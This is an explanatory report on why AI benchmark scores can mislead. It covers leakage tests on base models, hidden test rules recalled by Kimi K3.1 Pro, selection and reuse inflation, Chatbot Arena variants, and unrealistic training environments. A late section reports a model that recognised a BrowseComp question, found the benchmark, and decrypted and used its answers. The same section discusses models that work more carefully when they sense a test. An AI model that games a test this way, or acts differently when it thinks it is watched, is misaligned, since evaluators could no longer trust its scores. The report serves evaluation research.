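*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested for leaks without showing the model any part of the questions it was meant to recall. The researchers gave a base model a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark. They let it keep writing up to a fixed length limit, instead of stopping it after its answer as a testing program normally would. A base model will usually continue with more questions in the same format. The researchers checked whether those questions came from the benchmark's test set, excluding the question they had asked and the solved examples.

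An output counted as a match only if the model wrote out the complete question, any answer options or reading passage, and the reference answer together. Only differences in capitalization and spacing were allowed. A paraphrase did not count, nor did a working program that differed from the benchmark's own solution.

They ran the test on four base models and 20 benchmarks. Besides GSM8K and MMLU, the table below includes HumanEval (164 short programming problems), OpenBookQA (500 elementary science questions) and GPQA-Main (448 graduate-level science questions). The last row shows the scores when every leaked question is counted as wrong.

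| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K leaked | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU leaked | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| Average score, 20 benchmarks | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
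| Average with leaked questions marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base was very likely trained on OpenBookQA test questions. In one run, it answered an OpenBookQA question and then wrote 15 more, 14 of which matched the test set completely and in the same order. Scattered quotations on web pages would be unlikely to teach a model that order, so the training data probably included the test file itself or a copy of it. This doesn't show that anyone at Baidu put it there on purpose.

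The rule can also produce false matches. WinoGrande, a benchmark about ambiguous pronouns, consists of paired sentences that differ by one word, so a model that sees one sentence can easily write the other. The rule flags 13% to 14% of the benchmark as leaked for each of the four models. The study warns that these matches are not evidence of leakage, yet it still counts them as wrong answers in the adjusted average. They account for roughly a third of the small drops in average score for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Hy3-preview-Base.

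### How much the leaked questions were worth

Marking every leaked question wrong gives a lower limit on what a model can do. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100 to 3.66 because 158 of the 164 problems leaked and count as wrong, even though it solved all six that did not leak. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Hy3-preview-Base scored 76 and 89 on HumanEval with few leaks, so ERNIE could presumably solve far more than 4% of the problems without leaks.

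A more lenient correction drops the leaked questions and scores the model on the others. The study does not report this, but its figures are enough to work it out:

$$\text{score without leaked questions} = \frac{\text{adjusted score}}{1 - \text{share leaked}}$$

| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | Original score | Leaked questions marked wrong | Leaked questions dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.2 | 17.2 | about 86 |
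| GPQA-Main | 59.2 | 32.8 | about 50 |
| Average of 20 benchmarks | 85.2 | 68.6 | about 84 |

On GPQA-Main, ERNIE got about 76% of the leaked questions right and 50% of the others. The other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the whole test, so ERNIE's lead seems to have come entirely from questions it had seen. On most benchmarks, the difference between leaked and other questions is much smaller. ERNIE stays first among the four models when the leaked questions are dropped, but comes last when they get zero credit. Its fall in the ranking is therefore partly due to the harsh correction.

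The true figure is probably between 68.6 and 84. The lenient figure is likely too high, because the leak check misses some leaks and because leaked questions can help a model answer the others. The check appears to have missed many leaks on HumanEval+, which uses the same questions as HumanEval but grades the answers with more tests. ERNIE wrote out 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% counted as leaked, because the model's code rarely matched the reference solutions in that version of the dataset. After the correction, ERNIE still scored 78.66 on HumanEval+, compared with 3.66 on HumanEval. When the researchers required only the question to match, ERNIE's average over all 20 benchmarks fell further, to 60.93.

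A result of zero does not prove that the training data contained no test questions, because a model may have learned a question without writing it out in this setting. On MMLU, each run could produce only 256 tokens, enough for a few questions. The test is also less suitable for finished chat models, because post-training teaches them to stop after answering.

### Hidden rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

In tests where an agent has to carry out a task, there may be no question and answer to recite, so an evaluator can check for leakage by looking for signs that the model knows the hidden tests. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker did this in *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules* (2026), using Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of tasks that an agent performs by typing commands on a computer. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, they found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese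 company Moonshot AI, treated rules from the hidden tests as part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When they edited a task to contradict one of the rules, K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the experiment with one attempt per task. K3.1 Pro appeared to state a hidden rule on 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%), and Kimi K3 on 1 (1.6%). If the two models were equally prone to this, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in 50. The researchers then wrote the beginning of each model's reasoning to lead it to list its instructions, and the figures rose to 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%) for K3.1 Pro and 6 (9.1%) for Kimi K3.

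One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. K3.1 Pro listed the exact range that the hidden test allowed for each voice, though the task gave no ranges. This could have been a good guess, because music textbooks give standard ranges for choral voices. Guesses like that are one reason to be careful with the percentages, and another is that an automatic judge did the counting. Asking a model to list its instructions may also encourage it to invent some.

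The behaviour after the edit is harder to explain as guessing, because a model that had only guessed a sensible rule should drop it once the task contradicts it. The comparison with Kimi K3 suggests that the hidden tests, or material that revealed their rules, probably entered during post-training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the newer model as built on the same base as K3, with much more reinforcement learning. Moonshot reported a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but nobody has shown how much of that score depended on the hidden rules, since an agent might recall a rule on a task it would have passed anyway.

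### Private tests, dated tests and reports on the data

An evaluator who finds leakage should stop using the affected score and get one unaffected by leakage. The most reliable way is to use a test the developer has never seen, which an organization can write from its own work and keep off the web. The questions can still leak during use, because running a model through its developer's service sends the developer every question. A contract can forbid training on them, but the customer has to trust the developer to comply. Keeping a test secret also means that outsiders can't check it for wrong answers or unfair questions, and that other companies won't have published scores on it for comparison.

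A dated test uses only questions written after the model's training data ended, such as problems from a recent contest. Comparing a model's score on these questions with its score on an older benchmark can also reveal leakage in the older one. Suppose a model solves 80% of the problems from before its cut-off and 65% of those from after it. The earlier problems may have leaked into training, or the later ones may be harder. If a second model with a cut-off one year later also does well on the problems from that extra year, and its score then drops in the same way on problems from after its own cut-off, difficulty is no longer a good explanation.

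To use a test with dated questions, an evaluator needs the cut-off date for all the model's training data, including post-training data, but developers often state only the pre-training cut-off. Once the questions are public, the next model may train on them, so the test's makers have to keep writing new ones. Fresh tests of any kind don't protect against training aimed at a benchmark's general style.

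Developers can help by publishing a decontamination report describing how they searched for test questions and what they removed. *K2-Horizon* includes a fairly detailed one. Its developers searched all their data for 8-word matches with 208 benchmarks. The highest rate of matching documents was 0.026%, in a set of reasoning examples for post-training. Even that low rate could matter, because it would be 260 documents in every million, and HumanEval has only 164 problems.

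K2-Horizon's developers removed the matches for only the 18 benchmarks on which they report scores, so a customer who tests the model on one of the other 190 may be using leaked questions. They also had not finished cleaning the reasoning examples, where the rate was highest, when they collected the figures on removal. Other developers leave decontamination to whoever uses their data. The corpus that *MultiSynt/MT* describes was released without any, and a search for the English wording of a test question would miss a translation of it.

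A buyer can at least check whether a report covers the relevant benchmark, post-training data and reworded copies of test questions. If the training data are secret, the buyer can't verify the report's claims. Outsiders discovered the ZebraLogic leak only because the Olmo team had published its training data.

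## Checking whether repeated use of a test inflated the score

Even without a leak, test reuse may have inflated a score, and it is possible to calculate roughly by how much.

### How much luck the best score contains

Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model, and each would get 70% right on an endless supply of questions like those in the test. The test has 500 questions, so each score has a standard error of

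$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{500}} = 0.0205,$$

or about 2.05 points. Some versions will land above 70% and some below, purely by chance, and the developer publishes the highest. If the scores vary independently, the highest of 27 is on average about 2.0 standard errors too high. The published score will therefore be around 74.1%, although no version is better than 70%.

| Versions tried | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | Excess on 500 questions | Excess on 10,000 questions |
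|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.1 points | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.1 points | 1.1 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.6 points | 1.5 points |

The excess grows slowly with the number of versions, so the size of the test usually matters more than whether the developer tried 30 versions or 100.

Real versions also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If the true accuracies had a standard deviation of 2.05 points, the same as the sampling error, the highest-scoring of 27 versions would score about 5.8 points above the average version, and half of that lead would come from higher true accuracy. Picking a model by its test score is therefore a reasonable way to find a good one, but it is a mistake to publish that same score as an estimate of how good the model is.

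Versions of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so chance affects their scores similarly, and picking the best score inflates the result less than it would if the scores were independent. If every pair of scores has a correlation of $\rho$, the excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.9 would cut it from 4.1 points to 1.3.

This correlation is easy to overestimate. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) compared five versions of a small open model on MMLU and GSM8K. The correlation was about 0.90 across all the individual questions but only 0.46 for the average of the two benchmark scores. GSM8K had less than a tenth of the questions but counted for half of the average, so most of the chance variation in the average came from GSM8K, where the versions agreed much less than on MMLU. The average's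 correlation rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated MMLU's subjects, rather than its questions, as the random sample. With a correlation of 0.46, the best score among the 27 versions in the example would still be about 3 points too high. Under a range of assumptions, they calculate that 27 related versions need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

### Choices that build on earlier scores

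In the case described so far, the 27 versions existed before anyone saw a score. Developers more often look at the scores and then decide what to try next. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse, and it can inflate a score far more than choosing among versions fixed in advance.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives an extreme example. A contestant in a competition with yes-or-no questions submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that scored above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept submission is right slightly more often than wrong on the test questions, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 random submissions, the combined answers would score about 61%, compared with about 52.6% for the best single submission. On new questions, both would score about 50%, because the contestant has learned nothing about the subject.

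In general, the error from picking the best of $k$ fixed versions on $n$ questions grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. Under this attack, the error grows much faster, as $\sqrt{k/n}$.

Adaptive reuse of a test can inflate scores even when nobody intends to cheat. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst following a common routine on 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each made up of 10,000 random numbers and a random label. The analyst looked for variables that seemed related to the label in the training data, used the held-out data to confirm them, and built a classifier from the 500 best. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out data, although no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new data because the labels were random. The analyst had used the held-out data only to check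 the variables, but that was enough to make it useless for judging the classifier.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Both remedies from 2015 limit how much a developer can learn from each use of the test. For the reusable holdout, Dwork and colleagues put a program called Thresholdout between the developer and the held-out data. It compares a model's accuracy on the training data and the held-out data. If the two figures are close, it returns the training figure, so the developer learns only that they agree. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added. After it has done this a fixed number of times, it stops answering.

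The developer can ask an enormous number of questions this way, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. In the experiment with random data, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting, but its answers could be off by about 4 points, which is more than the difference between many competing models. Thresholdout also requires someone to keep the test private, so it can't protect a benchmark that anyone can download.

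Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where the organizer only needs to know the best score so far. In terms of accuracy, its rule is:

1. The organizer chooses a step size, say 2 points, and starts with no posted score.
2. When a submission arrives, the organizer scores it on the test without showing anyone the result.
3. If it beats the posted best by more than the step, the organizer posts the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
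4. Otherwise, the organizer posts the old best again.

If the posted best is 70%, a submission that scores 71.4% leaves it at 70%, and one that scores 72.6% raises it to 72%. A contestant who submits random answers learns almost nothing, because nearly all the submissions get the same reply. The posted score can rise only a limited number of times, since each rise must exceed the step. Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error is at most a constant times $(\log k / n)^{1/3}$.

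A fixed step is hard to choose in advance, so the Ladder also has a version that sets the step automatically. A new submission must beat the previous best by one standard error of the question-by-question difference between them. On 1,785 real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, this version hardly changed the ranking. That contest had already shown little overfitting, so the result mainly suggests that the Ladder does no harm to an honest competition.

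The Ladder is weaker when one contestant holds many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test questions needed for its guarantee then rises in proportion to the number of accounts. Language-model benchmarks raise a more current problem because they often report several scores at once. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that the penalty for adaptive reuse can grow exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches the square root of the number of submissions. Controlled attacks on four language-model benchmarks confirmed this weakness, but how often it affects ordinary development is still unknown.

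### What happened on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and Kaggle

By 2019, researchers had been reusing the test images of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (a set of small labelled pictures) for almost a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) to measure how much this reuse had inflated scores. They drew images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The new ImageNet test set had 10,000 images, so chance could account for only about 1 point of the ImageNet drop.

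The pattern across models suggested that something other than overfitting caused the drop in scores, although the drop had looked like a severe case of it. Later models had benefited from more years of tuning on the same images, so overfitting should have made their scores fall further. Instead, their scores fell less, and the ranking stayed almost the same.

| Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy on new images | Drop |
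|---|---|---|---|
| Best CIFAR-10 model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| Early CIFAR-10 method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| Best ImageNet model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the models' accuracies almost exactly matched those on the original ImageNet test. This evidence is fairly convincing but indirect. If reuse had inflated every model's score by the same few points, the ranking would look just as stable. The comparison is also less tidy in error rates than in percentage points, since the best CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled while the early method's did not quite double.

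Kaggle provides a cleaner test. It divides each competition's test set into two parts, usually at random, and shows contestants their scores on only one part until the competition ends. The two parts should be equally hard, so a systematic difference between the scores points to overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It found little overfitting, even in a competition with more than 35,000 submissions. Among the top submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the effect was typically less than 1 point.

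Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy were exceptions, with larger average gaps. One had a split that was not really random, and the others had very small test sets, such as 90 examples, or data from only seven people. There were also more small discrepancies than chance alone should produce, so some mild overfitting probably occurred. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. Many tests of AI agents have only a few hundred tasks, so the Kaggle results offer little reassurance about them.

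### Why the worst case was rare

One reason is that developers were not trying to exploit the test. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, adds that competing models make similar predictions, so the best score owes less to luck. Researchers also tend to publish only when they clearly beat the previous best. Blum and Hardt point out that people who use a test only to check for a clear improvement are following the Ladder's rule without knowing it.

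The amount of information a developer takes from the test puts a limit on overfitting. After ten yes-or-no answers, a developer with a fixed way of working can have ended up with at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ different models. With 95% confidence, none of their scores is too high by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1{,}024/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

The worst-case limit on the excess is 2.2 points for 10,000 questions and 10 points for 500, but the typical excess is smaller. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI agents that do machine-learning research.

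The old habits may not protect tests from automated development, because an AI agent can try thousands of changes and keep every one that raises the score by even a fraction of a point. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) cites several studies in which agents that kept querying a fixed benchmark accepted changes that were not improvements, and then did worse in deployment. The paper proposes a remedy, REUSE, which shows the agent only whether it may keep a change and divides a fixed allowance for false acceptances among all the sequences of decisions the agent could have received.

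Ordinary tuning also gives mixed results. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) looked at automated searches for the best training settings and found that about 60% of them did not overfit the validation score at all, while the rest did at least slightly.

### Meta's private variants on the Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating. Visitors keep bringing new questions, so there is no fixed list to leak, but a rating based on a limited number of votes still depends partly on luck.

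Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested many unreleased variants on the site and could choose which one to publish. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for vision. To see how much this could raise a rating, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

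Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. It also rejected a simulation in which testing ten variants raised the best rating by about 100 points, saying that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of ratings arbitrarily. Their paper elsewhere gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain fades as new votes arrive.

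Arena is right about the simulation, but a company exploits noise when it picks the best of many ratings. The identical copies had margins of about 21 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the standard error was about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good, independent variants would be rated about 22 points too high when chosen. If the model received as many new votes after release as before, the excess would fall to about 11 points. So the likely effect is much smaller than 100 points but large enough to move a model several places, at least at first.

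Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product. They also disagreed about access to private testing, which Singh and colleagues described as an unstated privilege of a few companies. Arena said its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants.

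Arena also argued that it is good to help companies find the model people like best. That is a fair defence of private testing, but not of publishing the winner's rating without fresh votes. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit private variants, for example to three at a time. Arena instead promised to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's policy as of April 2026, still lets every developer test multiple variants, and a model tested before release keeps a preliminary score until it has "enough fresh votes". Companies still receive the private results without having to publish them.

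New votes remove the luck from selection, but not any advantage from training on Arena data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. This is training targeted at a benchmark rather than test reuse. Arena objected that the gain may not carry over to human votes because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge.

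### Luck at the top of current leaderboards

A leaderboard's top score is somewhat inflated even if each company submits one model and never looks at the test beforehand, because the winner among many close competitors was probably lucky. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a smaller random sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked all the models on it, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full test. They then scaled the result to the size of the full test.

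The estimated excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models and 500 tasks, two models shared first place at 79.2%, and the estimated excess was 0.9 points. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Thirteen models were too close to the top for the test to separate them reliably.

Xu and colleagues checked the method by choosing winners on one half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. But it uses only the models on the public list, so it can't account for versions that a company tried privately and never submitted.

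### Keeping a log, a second test and a count of versions

Developers can prevent most of this inflation by keeping records. They should log every run on the test if anyone saw the score, including runs of abandoned versions and runs with a changed prompt or harness, along with the decision that followed. Automated searches that use the test should write to the same log. The log then shows how many versions were tried and which choices depended on earlier scores.

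Before work starts, the team should also divide its questions at random into two tests. It can use one for everyday comparisons, preferably with a rule like the Ladder's, and leave the other unused until it has chosen the final version. It should publish the score from the second test, even if it is lower. If the team dislikes that score and tries another version, it has used the second test to guide its choice and needs a new one.

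The difference between the winner's two scores is a rough estimate of the inflation. With 500 questions in each test, this difference has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so a single comparison could easily miss an inflation of 4.1 points. Either way, the second score is an unbiased estimate of the winner's performance on questions of that kind.

The published result should include the number of versions tried and the number of questions. With 27 versions and 500 questions, luck could have added about 4 points, or more if earlier scores guided later choices, so readers can treat a 1-point lead over a rival as a tie. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues for "no leaderboard without an audit trail", with details of leakage checks and faulty tests. The audit trail should also include the number of versions tried.

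If a company won't say how many versions of a model it tested privately, an outsider can calculate how many would be enough to explain its lead. Yang and Chen do this for different degrees of similarity between versions. On an older edition of the Open LLM Leaderboard, they compared each model with a neighbour in the ranking. Of the 394 leads, 391 were too small to count as evidence that the higher-ranked model was better, even if the company had tried only one version. One of the remaining three would no longer count if the company had tried three versions.

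## Checking whether the environment resembles the real work

A model can earn a high score without leaked questions or lucky selection and still disappoint in use because the test environment was unrealistic. Developers now train models in environments too. If the training and test environments leave out the same parts of a job, the model never learns to do those parts, and the test doesn't reveal the gap.

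### What an environment contains and how training uses it

For Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at startups that build environments. They describe an environment as the actions a model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and the surroundings that determine what those actions do, such as files or a simulated application. It starts in a fixed state, such as a project's code on a certain day. Some environments also have a simulated user, usually another language model playing a customer or colleague. A task adds a prompt and a grader. In a copy of the Airbnb website, for example, the prompt might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on given dates, and the grader would check the answer.

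In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, the grader scores the attempt, and the training program updates the model's parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. Many current methods have the model attempt each task several times and compare the results. In a simple version, attempt $i$ out of $k$, with grade $r_i$, gets the weight

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j.$$

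If two of eight attempts pass, each pass gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Training then makes the steps in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore look for tasks that are hard but possible. Several interviewees wanted the model to pass at least 2% to 3% of the time at the start.

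This formula uses only the grades, so training will reinforce a good habit only if the habit raises the grade in that environment. For example, if the instructions are always complete, asking about missing details never raises the grade, so training won't reinforce it.

Specialized startups, older data-labelling companies and the developers' own teams build environments. Barber and Denain heard that a simple copy of a website costs about $20,000 and a faithful copy of the office chat program Slack about $300,000. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, and exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones. These prices are a rough guide because the market was changing quickly. Environments for mathematics and coding came first, partly because answers are easy to check. Demand has since grown for office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records.

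Quality is the main difficulty as production grows. One researcher complained that many website copies are buggy, hastily written with AI, and useless for training. Sellers said finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. One company estimates that training on a single task costs about $2,400 in computing, so a bad $200 task can waste far more than its price.

The companies that sell training environments also build benchmarks, though one employee estimated that demand for training environments is 10 to 20 times the demand for benchmarks. Some training environments are adapted directly from benchmarks. The company Prime Intellect, for instance, has offered bounties for environments based on prominent benchmarks.

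### Sutskever's explanation

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave an explanation centred on this overlap in Patel's November 2025 podcast interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He was puzzled that models did so well on hard evaluations while their economic effect lagged far behind. He described asking a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when the user points that out, it brings back the first.

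Sutskever offered two possible explanations. One, which he called whimsical, was that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. The other was about how developers choose training material. In pre-training, when a model learns from an enormous amount of text, they hardly had to choose because they used all the data they could get. For reinforcement learning, they have to decide which environments to build. They want the new model to score well on evaluations at release, so they ask what training would help. Sutskever thought they do this inadvertently.

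This would matter less if models generalized well, because practice on test-like tasks would then improve their other work too. Sutskever thinks they generalize far worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and one who practises for 100 and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the student with 100 hours would probably have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the student with 10,000 hours, but even more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and generate variations.

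Patel asked what the less practised student had that the other lacked. Sutskever could only call it the "it" factor, but he later gave a partial answer. He said a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours because people can sense how well they are doing while they practise. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model gets no signal until it has finished and received a grade, which then applies to every step it took. A value function, which estimates during an attempt how well it is going, would make training more efficient, but Sutskever did not expect it to solve the deeper problem. He also doubted that evolution explains why people learn mathematics and coding so well, since both are too recent. He concluded that people must have a better way of learning, and said he had ideas about it that he could not discuss.

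This is an informed guess. Sutskever offered no measurements, and his company is betting that AI needs new research ideas more than larger versions of current methods.

### Whether broad training carries over

Patel suggested a simpler remedy. If training on coding contests doesn't teach a model good judgment about a real codebase, developers can add environments that do. They can afford many, since Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) calculates that $1 billion would buy a million environments at $1,000 each. It argues that companies have been improving their environments all along and that this is already part of the steady trend in AI progress, so better environments will probably continue the trend rather than cause a sudden jump. Like Sutskever, Redwood Research expects a gap, with ability on easily checked tasks running ahead of real-world usefulness.

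Even a million environments can't cover every situation. Just twenty yes-or-no features of a job, such as whether its records conflict, give about a million combinations. A model trained in many environments still has to generalize to new situations, but these will be closer to something it has practised than if it had trained in only a few.

The evidence that training carries over is mixed. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that models tend to improve on many benchmarks at once, so a single dimension of general capability dominates the scores. This could happen because training on some tasks improves performance on others, but it could also happen if developers bought environments resembling every well-known benchmark. The Remote Labor Index is better evidence because its projects are real commissions. The best model's automation rate on it rose from 2.5%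 to 41.3% in about a year. Developers may also have trained for freelance work, but such a large rise is hard to explain if training teaches models only to pass tests.

There is also evidence that models learn narrowly. One seller told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks don't transfer as well to other abilities. In the MuSR experiment on leaked questions, training helped with unseen questions of the same kind, but training on material about a similar topic made almost no difference. The models that led Epoch's benchmark index in November 2026 fell short of the standard Epoch sets for its own staff.

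Training seems to carry over fairly well to work with a clear brief and a checkable result, and less well to work that depends on judgment. This supports a milder version of Sutskever's account. His example of the two alternating bugs describes 2025 models, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

### What test environments leave out

Test environments usually come with complete instructions, because it seems unfair to fail a model for misreading a vague request. According to *RealSWE* (2026), which rewrites coding tasks as realistic user requests, SWE-bench Verified got its 500 tasks after professional developers reviewed 1,699 candidates and removed those with unclear descriptions or unsuitable tests. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) used an even stricter check when they revised another coding benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. A second engineer tested every rewritten instruction by solving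 the task from the text alone. The best agents now solve up to 99.4% of these tasks, which is good evidence that they can carry out a full specification, but not that they would notice a missing requirement.

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a set of 50 simulated tax cases with incomplete instructions, includes an example of this failure. A client who moved out of her home in August 2024 asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly answered that either date would satisfy the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it did not warn her that she would stop meeting that rule around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale were delayed. Surge sells training data and so benefits from finding such weaknesses, but a client would reasonably expect a tax adviser to mention the deadline.

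A model that can't work out which information to trust can still score well on a test with clean starting files. A real folder may hold three versions of a contract and a spreadsheet that nobody has updated since spring. Company code has similar problems, along with local rules that outsiders don't know. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests agents on private code licensed from companies, and the best combination of model and harness solved 38.8% of the tasks. The test has only ten tasks, so that figure could easily be off by 20 points. The tasks may also be hard for reasons unrelated to messy code.

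Simulated users are often too cooperative, which hides failures in dealing with people who mislead or interrupt. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (2026) describes a test in which a language model played a customer and tried to trick an agent into breaking company policy. Older agents gave in easily, while the four newest never did, but real customers will try tactics that a simulated one doesn't. *SWE-Touch* (2026) had users edit the code while an agent was working on it. Across nine models, scores fell by an average of 4.9 points on tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 3.4 on tasks from DeepSWE. Each benchmark supplied only 25 tasks, so each drop equals about one task per model, and the effect may be small or partly chance.

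Most test programs delete the environment after grading, so nothing the agent did has lasting consequences. An agent can write code that works today but is hard to change later, and this won't lower its score unless the grader checks for that. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) has agents work through repeated rounds of coding and finds that quality problems accumulate, including bloated code and deteriorating structure. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) lists failure to anticipate long-term consequences as one reason people still have to step in when Devin, the company's coding agent, works.

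Finally, a test ends when the agent submits its work and the grader runs. On the job, someone has to decide when the work is finished, and the client may ask for corrections a week later. A test with a fixed end point doesn't show whether an agent stops too early, or damages finished work when asked for a small change. Barber and Denain note that benchmarks usually cover a single exchange, though buyers increasingly want training environments with several.

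### Models that recognize a test

An artificial setting can also reveal that a model is being tested. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* describes a case, reported by Anthropic, in which Claude Opus 4.6 was answering a question from BrowseComp, a benchmark of web searches. After searching extensively, the model concluded that the question looked contrived and began looking for the benchmark it came from. It identified BrowseComp, decrypted the answers and used them.

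This took considerable skill, but the correct answer doesn't show that the model could have found the information through an ordinary search. Evaluators can prevent this particular shortcut by blocking pages that host the benchmark and reading the logs of unusually long searches.

A model's ability to recognize a test can distort its score even if it has no access to the answers. If it works more carefully whenever a setting looks like a test, it will do better on the test than in real use. Evaluators can search its written reasoning for mentions of being tested, but a model may recognize a test without saying so. A better check is to mix test tasks into a stream of real requests, with the same format and tools, and compare the model's behavior on them with its behavior on the standard version of the test.

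### MaxxBench and the problem of harder tasks

If a model does well on a task only because the task is familiar, a small change to it should lower the model's score. Gavin Lo and Justin Lo used this idea in October 2026 to build MaxxBench, the set of altered DeepSWE tasks. One change was to require lowercase filenames. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's makers wrote its 113 tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the open-source projects concerned, which limits leakage.

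*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* measured how much scores dropped when 89 tasks were altered. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Each model made four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one, under the same harness. Even on pessimistic assumptions, chance would rarely produce differences larger than 12 or 13 points. The true margin of error is probably smaller, because both versions use the same underlying tasks.

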